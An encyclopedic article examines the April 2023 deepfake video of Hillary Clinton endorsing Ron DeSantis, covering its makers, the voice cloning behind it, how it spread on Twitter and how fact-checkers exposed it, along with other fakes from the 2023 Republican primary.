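# The April 2023 deepfake of Hillary Clinton endorsing Ron DeSantis

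## The video, how it was made and who made it

On 11 April 2023, two supporters of Donald Trump released a short video on Twitter in which Hillary Clinton, the Democrat Trump beat in the 2016 presidential election, appeared to endorse Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, for president. Clinton had made no such endorsement. The video is a deepfake, which is video, image or audio made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI) so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. It drew hundreds of thousands of views, and some viewers believed it. Journalists soon cited it as an early sign of how AI might affect the 2024 election.

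The video looked like a clip from the cable news channel MSNBC. Malashenko (2023) transcribed the whole speech, which is under a hundred words long, in *Fact Check*, an article for the debunking site Lead Stories. Clinton appears to say that people might be surprised to hear it, but she likes DeSantis a lot and thinks he is the kind of man the country needs. "If Ron DeSantis got installed as President, I'd be fine with that," the voice says. It adds that the one thing she knows about him is that "when push comes to shove, Ron does what he's told", and that she can think of nothing more important, before ending with the words "Hail Hydra".

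Hydra is a terrorist organisation in Marvel's comics and films, and "Hail Hydra" is its members' salute. Know Your Meme's *Hail Hydra* traces the phrase to a comic of August 1965, but the joke here depends on the 2014 film *Captain America: The Winter Soldier*, in which the hero discovers that Hydra infiltrated the counter-terrorist agency S.H.I.E.L.D. decades ago. Clinton's salute therefore casts DeSantis as an infiltrator whom the other side has planted among the Republicans. The odd word "installed" fits that reading, as does a fake from eleven days earlier, which PolitiFact examined, in which DeSantis seems to credit a "uniparty" campaign, call himself the people's "assigned candidate" and sign off with "Hail Hydra". West, in *‘We will meme that disloyal dog into oblivion’*, explains that "uniparty" is a label for mainstream Republicans who supposedly work with Democrats against Trump's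 movement. Malashenko also noted how close "Hail Hydra" sounds to the Nazi salute, and Sellers (2023), in *FACT CHECK*, cited a University of Puget Sound paper on Hydra as an allegory for the Nazi Party.

In April 2023 Trump was already running for the 2024 Republican nomination, but DeSantis did not officially enter the race until 24 May. A Texas congressman had nevertheless endorsed DeSantis in March, and Thalen's Daily Dot report, *Trump fans try to ding Ron DeSantis with fake Hillary Clinton endorsement*, described a party split between the two men, with DeSantis popular but well behind. Clinton's endorsement could only hurt him among Republican primary voters. In their caption, the makers advised viewers to judge a candidate by "what opposition party leaders say about them", and another user who posted the clip that day called the endorsement the "kiss of death".

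### From a real interview to a false one

The makers started with real footage, an interview Clinton gave to Willie Geist on NBC's *Sunday TODAY* on 12 December 2021. She talked about a course she was teaching on the online platform MasterClass, about the 2016 campaign and about the chance that Trump would run again. KHOU, a Houston television station that carried a fact-check by the VERIFY team, reported that she did not mention DeSantis. Her clothes, her position and the background are the same in the interview and in the fake.

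The video carries an MSNBC logo, although *Sunday TODAY* airs on NBC, and VERIFY treated the mismatch as further evidence against the video. Snopes reported that MSNBC's programme *Morning Joe* replayed excerpts of the interview in December 2021, with the words "morning joe" under the channel's logo. The makers very probably worked from those excerpts. If so, the MSNBC frame was genuine and they needed to change only one line of it, replacing the programme's name with their own handle. (Snopes and the San Diego station KGTV both print the new label as "Rumble Rants"; the account's handle is @Ramble_Rants.) A viewer who knew MSNBC's schedule could have noticed the false label.

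The makers then replaced Clinton's real words with a voice clone. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, generated by a model from recordings of that person.

It is less certain whether they also used AI on the picture, and the voice may be the only part that was generated. Malashenko described authentic footage with a deepfake audio track, and VERIFY also said the audio had been replaced. Both noticed that Clinton's lips do not move in time with the words, as did Vivek J (2023) for the fact-checking site Logically Facts. One would expect this if the makers left her face alone, but it is not conclusive, because software that redraws a mouth can also synchronise it badly. The computer scientist Hany Farid found both a generated mouth and poor synchronisation in a later video by the same pair. When a commenter called the Clinton clip a deepfake, @Ramble_Rants agreed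 without saying which parts AI had produced.

Tuquero (2023), in *How a deepfake video of Ron DeSantis dropping out went viral*, distinguishes deepfakes, which require AI, from shallowfakes (or cheapfakes), which are misleading videos made with ordinary editing software and no AI. If the makers did not alter Clinton's face, they combined a deepfake soundtrack with shallowfake visuals. A Reuters story from May 2023, which ran in the Inquirer as *Deepfaking it* (2023), was less precise. It paired the Clinton clip with a fake of President Joe Biden ranting at a transgender person, and described both as videos created by AI algorithms trained on large amounts of online footage. The Biden fake was more elaborate. According to Lajka (2023), in the Associated Press report *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy*, its maker had altered Biden's mouth to match the new words. No fact-checker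 found a similar alteration in the Clinton video.

### Cloning a voice in early 2023

None of the fact-checks or news reports names the software behind Clinton's voice. The makers had several cheap options, the best known being ElevenLabs, a start-up that opened a test version of its speech platform in January 2023. Users uploaded a few minutes of somebody talking, typed a text, and got back audio that sounded like that person reading it. The company said it had developed the technology for dubbing films, audiobooks and games, but people quickly found other uses. Lajka reported that one of the clips in circulation by February, some two months before the DeSantis video, used a clone of Clinton's voice to read the same transphobic text as the fake Biden.

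*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) describes VALL-E, a research system that can imitate a speaker's voice from a three-second recording. A codec, which is a program for compressing sound, first converts speech into a string of discrete codes. A language model learns to predict those codes from phonemes, the units of sound that make up speech. To imitate a new speaker, the user gives the model the phonemes of the desired sentence and the codes of the speaker's recording. The model then produces codes for the new sentence in the same voice, and a decoder turns them into sound. Its developers found that VALL-E could also preserve the emotion and acoustic surroundings of the recording, which would help a cloned voice pass as part of a television interview. Nothing links VALL-E itself to the Clinton video, and commercial tools may have worked differently.

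Hobbyists who were making joke videos of politicians that spring described how they did it. A student in Oklahoma who goes by Pade told BuzzFeed News that he needed only "a few good voice clips", a couple of minutes of one person speaking with nothing else on the recording. He chose presidents partly because samples of their voices were easy to get, as samples of Clinton's were. Each of his videos lasted up to a minute and took him about two hours to make. Another creator, Regular Pat, told Wright, in *Why Biden, Trump, and Obama Arguing Over Video Games*, that the process was "shockingly easy" and that he added stutters and the odd "uh" to make the speech more realistic. The Clinton script has its own fillers ("You know", "Yeah, I know", "I mean"), which its writer may have added for the same reason.

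The digital producer Zach Silberberg and a colleague got their first month of ElevenLabs for $1, used up the allowance within a day, and then paid $10 each for the next tier. The Associated Press used a free program to imitate two film actors in a few minutes. DeepMedia, which develops tools for detecting synthetic media, estimated for Reuters that cloning a voice had cost $10,000 in server and training costs until late 2022, and that start-ups now offered it for a few dollars. The lower figure matches what Silberberg and the colleague paid. The higher one should carry less weight, since a company that sells detection tools benefits if people believe that deepfakes have suddenly multiplied. Audio deepfake tools had existed for years, but in the view of the deepfake specialist Henry Ajder, ElevenLabs made high quality available to ordinary users.

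Later experiments give some idea of how convincing such voices are. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, whose instant cloning by then cost as little as $5 a month, and recruited 604 listeners. One group heard pairs of clips and judged whether both were of the same person. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they judged the voices to be the same person's about 80% of the time. A separate group judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated, and recognised the AI ones about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

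Those figures do not apply directly to Clinton. The clips lasted about five seconds on average and the speakers were strangers to the listeners, whereas most Americans have heard Clinton for decades. Barrington and colleagues treat political speech as a special case for that reason. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI voices seem more human than real ones, as some AI faces do, and found that they do not. Still, the fact-checkers who examined the Clinton video criticized the lips and hardly mentioned any fault in the voice, which Malashenko thought resembled hers.

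### The makers and the Dilley Meme Team

Both makers work under pseudonyms. @Ramble_Rants posted the earliest copy of the video that VERIFY could trace, and in replies the same day named @C3PMeme as a partner in making it. C3PMeme calls itself a "meme making droid". Snopes found that its website held fake videos of Biden and other false MSNBC footage. Its Twitter profile described its work as entertainment.

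C3PMeme defended the Clinton video to the Daily Dot, arguing that her saying "Hail Hydra" at the end was a suitable disclaimer. The pair also hoped the video would teach people not to believe everything they see on a screen, and C3PMeme added that "the entire media complex is a deepfake". C3PMeme conceded that people could use deepfakes for "really bad purposes", and said that the two were getting better at making them every day and would need to be careful.

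"Hail Hydra" was a joke for viewers who recognized it. @Ramble_Rants told one commenter "I'm glad you got it and laughed", and people who only wanted to deceive would hardly have put their handle under the logo. But the phrase is a weak disclaimer, because it comes after the whole endorsement and means nothing to viewers who don't know the Marvel films. Thalen quoted one viewer who repeated the line about DeSantis doing as he is told and then asked what "Hail Hydra" meant. The caption carried no warning either. The clip served Trump whether viewers laughed at it or took it as proof against DeSantis.

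In September 2023 Tuquero reported for the fact-checking outlet PolitiFact that @Ramble_Rants and @C3PMeme seemed to be part of a network of accounts supported by the Dilley Meme Team, a group of mostly pseudonymous pro-Trump video makers led by the podcaster Brenden Dilley. Tuquero also found that the company that owns the team, Counter Productions Digital Media, listed "deepfakes & shallowfakes" among its services. On its website, the company promised of these that "no one will ever know the difference but us!", which seems at odds with C3PMeme's talk of disclaimers.

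Tuquero wrote "appear", and the web pages date from five months after the Clinton video, so this evidence does not prove that either maker belonged to the team in April. CNN (2024) later counted @Ramble_Rants among the team's members. The motive predated the video by at least ten weeks, since on 29 January 2023 Dilley promised on Twitter to meme DeSantis "into oblivion" and make him "permanently unelectable".

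Dilley had little standing in conventional politics. He got 823 votes in the Republican primary when he ran for Congress in Arizona in 2018. In December 2023, West counted 28 contributors on his team's website, nearly all under aliases. The group called itself "Trump's Online War Machine". Jones, writing for the Middlebury Institute, found a section for "Deepfakes and Shallowfakes" on the team's video page, next to sections for song parodies and campaign messaging. She described the team as separate from Trump's official campaign.

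The team was separate from Trump's campaign but had ties to it. The BBC's *The pro-Trump ‘meme team’ behind video referencing ‘Reich’* reported in May 2024 that official Trump accounts had shared dozens of the team's videos and images in recent months, and that the campaign had played some at its events. Dilley and his colleagues boasted of gifts, press passes to rallies and invitations to Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida resort. The BBC found no indication that the campaign funded them, but it traced at least $7,000 that Dilley and his company had given to Trump's campaign, allied political committees and the Republican National Committee.

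Accounts differ on how closely the campaign and the meme team worked together. Gogarty (2024), in *The unhinged MAGA “meme team” apparently behind Trump's “unified Reich” video*, quoted reporting that the campaign had privately asked team members for specific content and had given them behind-the-scenes footage at least once. Her employer, Media Matters, is a left-wing watchdog, but the reporting she quoted relies on the word of team members, who had their own reasons to sound important. According to *The politics of memes*, an Associated Press report from June 2024 published by ABC News, the campaign denied coordinating with the group but said it appreciated outside creators.

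The group's work reached Trump's own account on his social network, Truth Social, on Monday 20 May 2024. That morning @Ramble_Rants posted one of its own videos, a 30-second clip of imaginary newspaper headlines about a Trump victory, and by the afternoon Trump's account had posted it too. Small print under one headline referred to the "creation of a unified Reich". Biden called the phrase Hitler's language, and the post was deleted by the next morning. The campaign blamed a staffer for sharing the work of a "random account". The Associated Press attributed the video to @Ramble_Rants in a report that WHYY published as *Trump account posts, then deletes, social media video about election victory*.

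That clip was probably not a deepfake. CNN traced the phrase to Enes Şimşek, a freelance designer near Istanbul, who had pasted a sentence about Germany after 1871 into a newsreel template as dummy text. He sold the template for $21 and had sold 16 copies. @Ramble_Rants also said the clippings came with a template, and The Washington Times (2024) said the video appeared to be made from one. None of the three outlets mentions AI. The affair is evidence that a video went from @Ramble_Rants to Trump's own account within hours, but it is weak evidence of the group's skill with deepfakes. It also happened thirteen months after the Clinton video, and none of the reporting on the team shows that the campaign ordered the Clinton video.

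## How it spread and how it was shown to be fake

### The first day

The Clinton video was on Twitter by about 8 a.m. New York time on Tuesday 11 April 2023. None of the news reports or fact-checks gives an hour, but every Twitter post has an ID number that encodes when it was posted, and several of these numbers survive in links. Dividing an ID by 4,194,304, dropping the remainder and adding 1,288,834,974,657 gives the time in milliseconds since the start of 1970. The reply in which @Ramble_Rants admitted making the video has the ID 1645800422375043075, which puts it at 14:46 UTC, or 10:46 a.m. in New York, on 11 April.

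Most of the other numbers come from Community Notes, originally called Birdwatch, a system in which Twitter users write corrections to posts and rate each other's corrections. Birdwatch Archive (2023), a website that copies the notes, has at least nine about this video. The notes have the same kind of ID, and the site also lists a creation time for some of them, so the formula can be tested. For a note of 12 April, the time calculated from the ID matches the listed time to within a millisecond.

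| UTC (approximate) | New York | Event | Where the ID or time appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April, 12:08 | 08:08 | Earliest known post of the video, account unknown | Birdwatch Archive |
| 12:51 | 08:51 | Another post of the video | Birdwatch Archive |
| 14:13 | 10:13 | A user writes the earliest known note calling it AI-generated | Birdwatch Archive |
| 14:46 | 10:46 | @Ramble_Rants admits making it | Thalen |
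| 17:33 | 13:33 | A user replies, apparently believing the endorsement | Thalen |
| 20:55 | 16:55 | A user writes a note linking to the Daily Dot's report | Birdwatch Archive |
| 22:13 | 18:13 | Another post of the video | Birdwatch Archive |
| 12 April, 03:14 | 23:14 (11 April) | A user writes a note linking to Snopes's fact-check | Birdwatch Archive |

All of these times were calculated from ID numbers except the last, which the archive lists directly. The archive does not identify the account behind the 12:08 post, so that post may be the original or a copy. VERIFY found no upload earlier than the one by @Ramble_Rants. If there was none, the original went up at 12:08 or before, and the admission came at least two hours and 37 minutes later.

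The earliest note was written 33 minutes before the maker's admission, so at least one user had recognised the fake without the maker's help. As evidence, the writer linked to Detect Fakes, an MIT Media Lab project on spotting deepfakes in general, which could not show whether this particular video was fake.

@Ramble_Rants admitted making the video in a reply that read "I know, I made it w @C3PMeme", followed by "Hail Hydra!!" Thalen reported that the reply was to the Hodgetwins, a popular conservative duo, and according to Sellers, the comment it answered had already called the video a deepfake. People who watched the clip without opening the replies would have missed the exchange.

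### View counts, reposts and later returns

The published view counts overlap, so they cannot be added together. Thalen's article in the Daily Dot reported more than 400,000 views for the footage as its two makers had shared it. The article was online by 20:55 UTC, so unless the site later revised the number, the video reached that figure within its first day. Sellers, writing for Check Your Fact, reported more than 700,000 views by 17 April for the video posted by the user who had admitted the fake, which is very probably the same post Thalen had counted six days earlier.

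VERIFY's figure, also more than 400,000, is for a different post. Its caption announced as "Breaking News" that Clinton "has ENDORESED" the governor, and misspelled his name too. The original drew over 700,000 views within a week, and one repost drew over 400,000. Adding the two would not give the number of people who saw the video, since the same person could see both posts, or one of them several times. Snopes found more copies on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, but nobody seems to have published view counts for those.

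The repost that VERIFY examined is more worrying than the original, although the original had more views. @Ramble_Rants captioned the original with a sly remark about judging candidates by what their opponents say of them, but did not state that Clinton had endorsed DeSantis. The repost presented the joke as news and, as a new upload, lacked the replies in which the maker had owned up. Vivek J found another post with the caption "BREAKING: Hillary Clinton just endorsed Ron DeSantis". A third, from 11 April, called the candidate "Rob DeSantis" and his campaign "the meatball campaign", after an insulting nickname for him. Its author may have been joining in the mockery, but the caption still presented the endorsement as fact. A later fake by the same makers also lost its label when another account reposted it as "breaking news" in September 2023, as Tuquero reported.

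The makers' handle, @Ramble_rants, stayed under the MSNBC logo, and Malashenko could see it in the "Rob DeSantis" post. A viewer who was already suspicious could have followed it back to the admission.

The video came back in May, shortly before DeSantis entered the race. Birdwatch Archive has two notes from 23 May that link to a Reuters fact-check. The writer of one called the clip an AI-generated "deep fake". By the same calculation, the post it was attached to dates from 20 May, four days before DeSantis's announcement. Vivek J's article followed on 26 May. On 27 May, someone wrote in another note in Birdwatch Archive, on a post made four hours earlier, that there was no evidence of Clinton supporting DeSantis. The writer did not mention a video, so the note may concern an ordinary written claim.

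The evidence that the video spread again in July is weaker. Malashenko wrote on 7 July that it "has continued to resurface", but the article examines the 11 April post with the misspelled name. That post was still online three months later and still seemed worth fact-checking, but this does not establish a new burst of sharing.

### How the fact-checkers established that it was fake

Snopes, VERIFY, KGTV, Sellers, Vivek J and Malashenko all judged the video fake. Their methods overlapped but differ a good deal in what they can prove. Reuters also published a fact-check, *Video of Hillary Clinton endorsing Ron DeSantis is AI-generated*.

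VERIFY searched for the earliest upload using InVID, a video forensics tool, and RevEye, which runs a reverse image search on a single frame. Both led to @Ramble_Rants. Such a search only finds public copies that a search engine has indexed, so it cannot rule out an earlier copy that somebody deleted or shared privately. Finding the first uploader also does not by itself identify the maker or show that a video is fake, but the search led VERIFY to the replies where the maker had admitted faking it.

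Matching a frame to the source footage provided stronger evidence. Vivek J's reverse image search found a CNBC article from February 2022 with what looked like a still from the same video. The picture was labelled as coming from the *Today* show of 12 December 2021, and a search for that episode led to the full interview on YouTube, where Malashenko also found the footage. The footage was therefore sixteen months old when the supposed endorsement appeared, and Clinton did not mention DeSantis in the interview as broadcast.

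This argument has a small gap. The clothes, position and background that the fact-checkers compared would also match an unbroadcast part of the same interview, in which Clinton could in theory have said something else. Comparing her gestures in the two videos, movement by movement, would have closed the gap, but none of the six fact-checkers describes doing this. The alternative is still very unlikely, because Clinton would have had to end an answer to Willie Geist with "Hail Hydra" without anyone at NBC mentioning it.

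Clinton's lips did not match the sound. Malashenko argued that this rarely happens on a major network, where equipment records sound and picture together and editors normally reject footage they cannot resynchronize. The mismatch is a fair reason for suspicion, but copying and re-uploading can also put a genuine clip out of sync. Nor does it show who replaced the sound or how. Matching lips would not have proved the video genuine, because a more careful forger could have avoided the fault.

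Some fact-checkers found a quicker clue in the on-screen label. Snopes pointed out that MSNBC had no programme with the name shown under its logo. This proves that somebody altered the frame, but not that anybody altered the words, since people often stamp their handles on authentic clips.

Genuine footage of the interview could carry an MSNBC logo, because *Morning Joe* showed excerpts. VERIFY therefore went too far in its second inference from the logo, when it counted the interview's NBC origin against the video and added that Clinton had not given MSNBC an interview since at least 8 March 2023. Sellers described the original as a clip of Clinton on MSNBC. A viewer who rejected the video only because the interview came from NBC would have been right that it was fake, but could have rejected the real excerpt for the same reason.

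Several of the fact-checkers also looked for a real endorsement. VERIFY checked Clinton's social media accounts and website. Sellers did the same, looked for credible news reports, and noted that DeSantis had not addressed the claim. Malashenko searched Google News for "Clinton endorsed DeSantis" and found only irrelevant results and other fact-checks. Their failure to find an endorsement is strong evidence that the clip was fake, because endorsements are meant to be public and a former Democratic nominee backing a leading Republican on national television would have been widely reported. A failed search is usually weaker evidence, and it would be a poor test of a clip of a supposedly private remark.

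Malashenko also cited two of Clinton's tweets as evidence of her real opinion. In mid-April she mocked DeSantis over his legal conflict with Disney by tweeting an old picture of her family with a Disney character. In May, less than a day before his announcement, she tweeted that his Florida was not safe for people of color, LGBTQ+ people or even large corporations. Both tweets came after the video, so they could not have helped anyone judge it on the first morning. VERIFY, Sellers and Malashenko all asked Clinton or her office for comment, but none of them printed a reply, and the case against the video never included a denial from her.

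All six fact-checks cite the maker's admission. People sometimes take credit for other people's hoaxes, but the other evidence strongly supports this admission: the maker's account had posted the earliest known copy, its handle was in the frame, and C3PMeme confirmed the collaboration to the Daily Dot. Even without the admission, the fact-checkers could have shown that the endorsement was fake by comparing it with the old interview, where the words are different.

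The frame match, the loose lip movements and the absence of news reports would not have been enough to show that the makers used AI, because a skilled impressionist dubbed over the same footage would have produced all three. None of the six fact-checks describes running software that estimates whether a voice is synthetic. They rely mainly on the makers' own description of the clip to call it a deepfake. There is no good reason to doubt that description, given the other deepfakes on the makers' accounts, but the fact-checkers had much stronger evidence that the clip was fake than that it was AI-generated.

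### Who saw the corrections, and who believed the video

Twitter's users wrote corrections quickly, but probably few viewers saw them. As Poynter (2022) explained a few months earlier, a note becomes visible under a post only once the system's algorithm classifies it as helpful, based on factors including positive ratings and bipartisan consensus. Birdwatch Archive gives the status history of four of the nine notes that clearly concern the video: those on the posts of 12:08, 12:51 and 22:13 on 11 April, and the one on the post of 20 May. All four have only ever had the status "needs more ratings", so ordinary readers of those posts would not have seen them.

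The reason may be that few people rated them. The archive lists ratings at only two times for the note on the 12:08 post and at four for the note on the 22:13 post, the earliest of them on 20 April, nine days after the video appeared. For the other five notes, the archive preserves individual votes. For example, one person rated the earliest note "helpful" at 15:48 UTC on the first day, and notes from 12 and 15 April each received the same vote. Individual votes don't show how the system rated a note overall, so Twitter may have displayed some of these five notes, but no available record confirms that it did.

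The notes' timing would have limited their effect anyway. The note on the 12:08 post appeared fifteen hours after it, and the note on the 12:51 post nearly twenty-five hours after it. The makers' upload had probably passed 400,000 views before anyone wrote either note.

The best evidence that the video deceived people is a small number of replies. Thalen quoted a user who repeated "Ron does what he is told!" and thought that praise from Clinton was "not a good look" for DeSantis. The reply linked beside that quotation dates from about 17:33 UTC, nearly three hours after the admission. Others took the clip as proof that DeSantis was "compromised", or concluded that somebody would rig the next election in his favor. The script invited these reactions, so they are a little hard to interpret. A Trump supporter could repeat the line about DeSantis obeying orders because it was useful, without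 much of an opinion on whether Clinton had said it.

The best-known person the video seems to have unsettled was Juanita Broaddrick, a Trump supporter who has accused Bill Clinton of raping her in 1978, which he denies. Thalen wrote that the footage "appeared to confuse" her and left her scratching her head, which suggests doubt rather than belief. The article's subheading quotes a similarly doubtful question, "Is this AI or WTF?", without naming the person who asked it.

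Thalen wrote that numerous users quickly identified the clip as AI-made, and Vivek J saw people calling it a deepfake even under reposts captioned "BREAKING". VERIFY reported that "hail hydra" appeared in "nearly every Twitter reply to the video from @Ramble_Rants". This could refer to viewers' replies, which would mean that most people who answered the original post understood that it was a joke, or to replies @Ramble_Rants wrote, which would confirm only that the maker was enjoying the joke.

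These reactions do not show what proportion of viewers believed the endorsement, because people who reply to political posts are a small and unusual part of the audience, and journalists picked out replies that illustrated a point. View counts record only that a post appeared on a screen, not whether the viewer laughed, believed the endorsement or scrolled past. A viewer who did believe it may already have preferred Trump. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2024) presents a database of political deepfakes that holds the content, its metadata and descriptions coded by researchers. Such data can help to compare fakes with one another, but measuring persuasion would have required asking viewers what they thought of DeSantis before and after they watched, or comparing them with similar people who never saw the clip. No published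 study appears to have done either for this video, and its effect on Republican voters is unknown.

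## Other fakes of the 2023 Republican primary

Fact-checkers and reporters examined other fakes from the 2023 primary. Five of them help put the Clinton video in context because they range from an obvious joke to a campaign attack that hid fake pictures among real ones.

### The "assigned candidate" clip

On 30 March 2023, the day Trump was indicted in Manhattan, a fake video of DeSantis at a podium began to circulate. Snopes found it on the account @ramble_rants, and NBC News attributed it to that account. In the video, DeSantis appears to boast that although he is 30 points behind in the polls "with zero credibility", the indictment leaves people no choice but to accept him as their "assigned candidate". He ends with "Hail Hydra". The real DeSantis had called the indictment "un-American" and said that Florida would not help with an extradition request.

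Snopes concluded that somebody had slightly edited real footage and paired it with fake audio. It could not identify the footage, though the clothes and background resembled those at an event for DeSantis's book on 1 March. Settles (2023), in *Ron DeSantis did not announce his presidential candidacy*, also thought the mouth looked digitally edited. The makers therefore probably altered the face as well as the voice. Nobody has established that the makers of the Clinton video did both.

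Few attentive viewers should have believed the clip, in which the fake DeSantis says he has no credibility while standing at a podium with a sign that reads "Stealing Your Future". The Twitter version also ended with a graphic that Settles had seen in another DeSantis fake, but a copy posted on TikTok the next day ended before the graphic appeared. Under that copy, one user asked "Did he say Hail Hydra???" and another wrote "Really did he just say that. Oh hell no." The Twitter account reshared the clip several days later and called it a meme. Sellers (2023) reported in *Did Ron DeSantis Say The People ‘Will Have No Choice’* that DeSantis's office had issued a denial.

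The same thing had happened to an earlier fake, built on DeSantis's February 2022 speech to a conservative conference. According to Settles's *Deepfake video alters Ron DeSantis' speech and skews his political record* (2023), a TikTok version from 11 March ended with emojis and graphics that showed it was a joke, and the user who posted it called it a "bad lip reading" in the comments. The Instagram copy cut off before the graphics.

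The Clinton video followed an existing formula: real footage, a false voice, a confession that DeSantis serves the establishment, and the Hydra salute. It differed in giving the confession to one of his supposed patrons, who could more plausibly praise him than he could denounce himself. On 23 April Brenden Dilley, the leader of the Dilley Meme Team, posted another fake, in which DeSantis says that leadership is about "fooling the voters" and ends with "Hail Hydra!" It had just over 18,000 views when Check Your Fact's *Did Ron DeSantis Say Leadership Is About ‘Fooling The Voters?’* (2023) examined it. By then, followers of these accounts could have recognised the phrase as a kind of signature, which gives some support to C3PMeme's claim that it worked as a disclaimer, but only for them.

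### The Twitter Spaces parody

DeSantis announced his candidacy on 24 May in a conversation with Elon Musk on Twitter Spaces, the platform's live audio feature, but technical faults disrupted the event. That evening Trump shared a two-minute parody of it. In the parody, the financier George Soros struggles with his microphone, and the FBI asks how to "take out Trump", then hurriedly leaves when Musk points out that everyone can listen. Former vice president Dick Cheney coughs, Adolf Hitler yells in German, and the devil also appears. When DeSantis says he is running, the others reply that they already knew. An imitation of Trump then interrupts and insults them all.

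Gizmodo's *Trump Trolls DeSantis and Musk With a Hitler Deepfake* credits the Trump campaign with creating the parody, while Fox News wrote only that Trump's team "put up" the video. Loh reported in *The Trump-DeSantis showdown is now official* that Trump had reposted it and that it came from a private account on the video site Rumble. Loh's report is more specific, and Trump regularly shared outsiders' work, so it is safer to say that he distributed the video than that his campaign made it.

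Loh heard a mixture of old recordings, lines spoken by an unknown person and AI-generated dialogue that copied even Musk's "uh, uh". None of the three reports mentions a label. Another creator labelled a parody of the same launch "PARODY w/AI assist" in its caption, which Language Log's *Failure to Launch* reproduced. Trump's version hardly needed a label, since no reasonable viewer could think Hitler had joined the call. The people Fox News quoted were amused or appalled, and none seems to have wondered whether the event was real.

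The next morning, C3PMeme, one of the Clinton video's makers, posted a scene from the sitcom *The Office* with DeSantis in the part of a manager who will not admit that he is wearing a woman's suit. New Times Broward-Palm Beach's *Governor Ladypants* reported more than 300,000 views for that post and over half a million for a retweet by Donald Trump Jr. The post was also plainly a joke, but it brought C3PMeme's work to Trump's family about six weeks after the Clinton video.

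### The Bill Gates endorsement

In the fake most like the Clinton video, Bill Gates appears to endorse DeSantis. It is also the fake about which least is known. Sellers examined it on 2 June in *No, Bill Gates Did Not Endorse Ron DeSantis For President*. Gates appears to say that "we simply have to push forward with the great reset" and that this is why he supports DeSantis. The Great Reset was the World Economic Forum's name for its pandemic recovery plan, which conspiracy theorists took for a plot to run the world. The joke is the same as in the Clinton video, since a figure whom many Trump supporters distrust gives DeSantis unwelcome praise.

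The method looks the same too. The maker dubbed new words over an interview Gates gave to Savannah Guthrie on NBC's *TODAY* in May 2022, and they do not match his lip movements. Sellers called the clip "digitally created" but did not say that AI had produced the voice, which is likely a clone.

Nobody seems to have publicly identified the maker. The resemblance to the Clinton video might point to @Ramble_Rants and C3PMeme, but by June anyone who had read a fact-check of that video knew how it was made, and the words Sellers quoted do not include the Hydra salute. Sellers does not mention a label or a watermark. Without them, viewers had only the lips and the caricature to tell them the video was fake, and the caricature would not have helped those who already believed that Gates was plotting a great reset, because it matched what they expected him to say.

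Gates never mentions DeSantis in the interview, which is much stronger evidence that the clip is fake than Sellers's point that the interview took place a year before DeSantis entered the race. That point is weak because people do endorse candidates before they declare, as a Texas congressman had done for DeSantis. The clip had about 24,000 views when Sellers checked it, a small fraction of the Clinton video's audience, and there is no sign that it spread much further.

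### Trump embracing Fauci

On 5 June the DeSantis campaign released a fake of its own. Its rapid-response account, DeSantis War Room, tweeted a 44-second video attacking Trump for not firing Anthony Fauci, the public health official who became the face of the government's response to COVID-19 and whom many conservatives detest. The video opens with Trump saying "You're fired!" on his reality show *The Apprentice*, then shows clips of him explaining why he would not fire Fauci. At the 25-second mark, six pictures of the two men together fill the screen, three of which show Trump hugging or kissing Fauci.

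AFP's *Ron DeSantis ad uses AI-generated photos of Trump, Fauci* (2023) first identified those three as fakes. The other three are genuine news or government photographs, which VERIFY's *No, these photographs of Trump hugging Fauci are not real* traced to 3, 20 and 25 March 2020. Reverse image searches found no earlier copy of any of the fake embraces. In one, the sign on the wall of the White House briefing room reads "MEHTHAP". In another, Trump's left hand has no thumb and blends into his right. Matthew Stamm of Drexel University ran a forensic analysis for Reuters' *With apparently fake photos, DeSantis raises AI ante* that consistently classed the three images as fake. Traces in the images suggested they were made by a diffusion model, the type of image generator behind products such as DALL-E.

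Fact-checkers had a harder task here than with the Clinton video, because an image generated from scratch has no source footage to compare it with. The evidence that the image is fake consists of visual flaws, results from detection software, and the unlikelihood that photographers missed a president kissing his adviser. Better image generators would remove the visual flaws.

The campaign did not warn viewers that the pictures were fake, and the caption over them read "REAL LIFE TRUMP". Semafor's *DeSantis campaign shares fake Trump/Fauci images, prompting new AI fears* (2023) took this as a contrast with the "REALITY TV TRUMP" of the opening. The editors surely meant it that way, but the caption also implied that the pictures were real. Will Adler of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Semafor that people could "reasonably think these are real pictures". Hany Farid thought it "particularly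 sneaky" to mix them with authentic ones, which lend them credibility. The fakes also exaggerated a real relationship, since Trump and Fauci had worked side by side and Trump had kept Fauci on. Viewers therefore had less reason to question an embrace between them than Clinton's salute to Hydra.

The DeSantis campaign did not tell Reuters or Semafor whether it had used AI. A person with knowledge of its operation replied that the video was "a social media post" and not an ad, and asked why Trump's team had been "continuously posting fake images and false talking points to smear the governor". The accusation had some basis, since Trump had shared an image of DeSantis on a rhinoceros, a pun on RINO, "Republican in name only". But Reuters noted that Trump seemed to have shared mainly obvious fakes, and his team accused DeSantis's side of "pretending to not know the difference" between memes and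 deceitful images. That distinction holds for the rhinoceros image and the Spaces parody, but it is less clear for the Clinton video, which Trump's supporters called a meme and some viewers believed.

Republicans who backed Trump protested loudly. Senator J.D. Vance called the images "completely unacceptable", and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene wanted them taken down (Michigan Public, *DeSantis campaign shares apparent AI-generated fake images of Trump and Fauci*). On 13 June, the advocacy group Public Citizen asked DeSantis to remove and disavow them (Wilkins, 2023). The tweet was still up that day, as a screenshot in *Images Do NOT Show Trump Hugging Fauci* (Malashenko, 2023) shows. A Community Note quickly appeared under the video, but it was about a different point, that Trump had technically lacked the authority to fire Fauci (Covucci, *‘Now I’m 0% for DeSantis’*). War Room mocked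 the complaints by adding a disclaimer to its next video that "planes cannot actually dance".

AI Incident Database's *Ron DeSantis's Presidential Campaign Released Twitter Video Containing AI Images* describes the video as possibly the first use of deepfakes by a major US presidential campaign to mislead voters. The uncertainty is warranted because no one outside the campaign knows who chose the pictures or whether that person knew they were false. Even so, the video was the most deceptive of the five fakes, and it came from a candidate's official campaign.

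### DeSantis leaves the race

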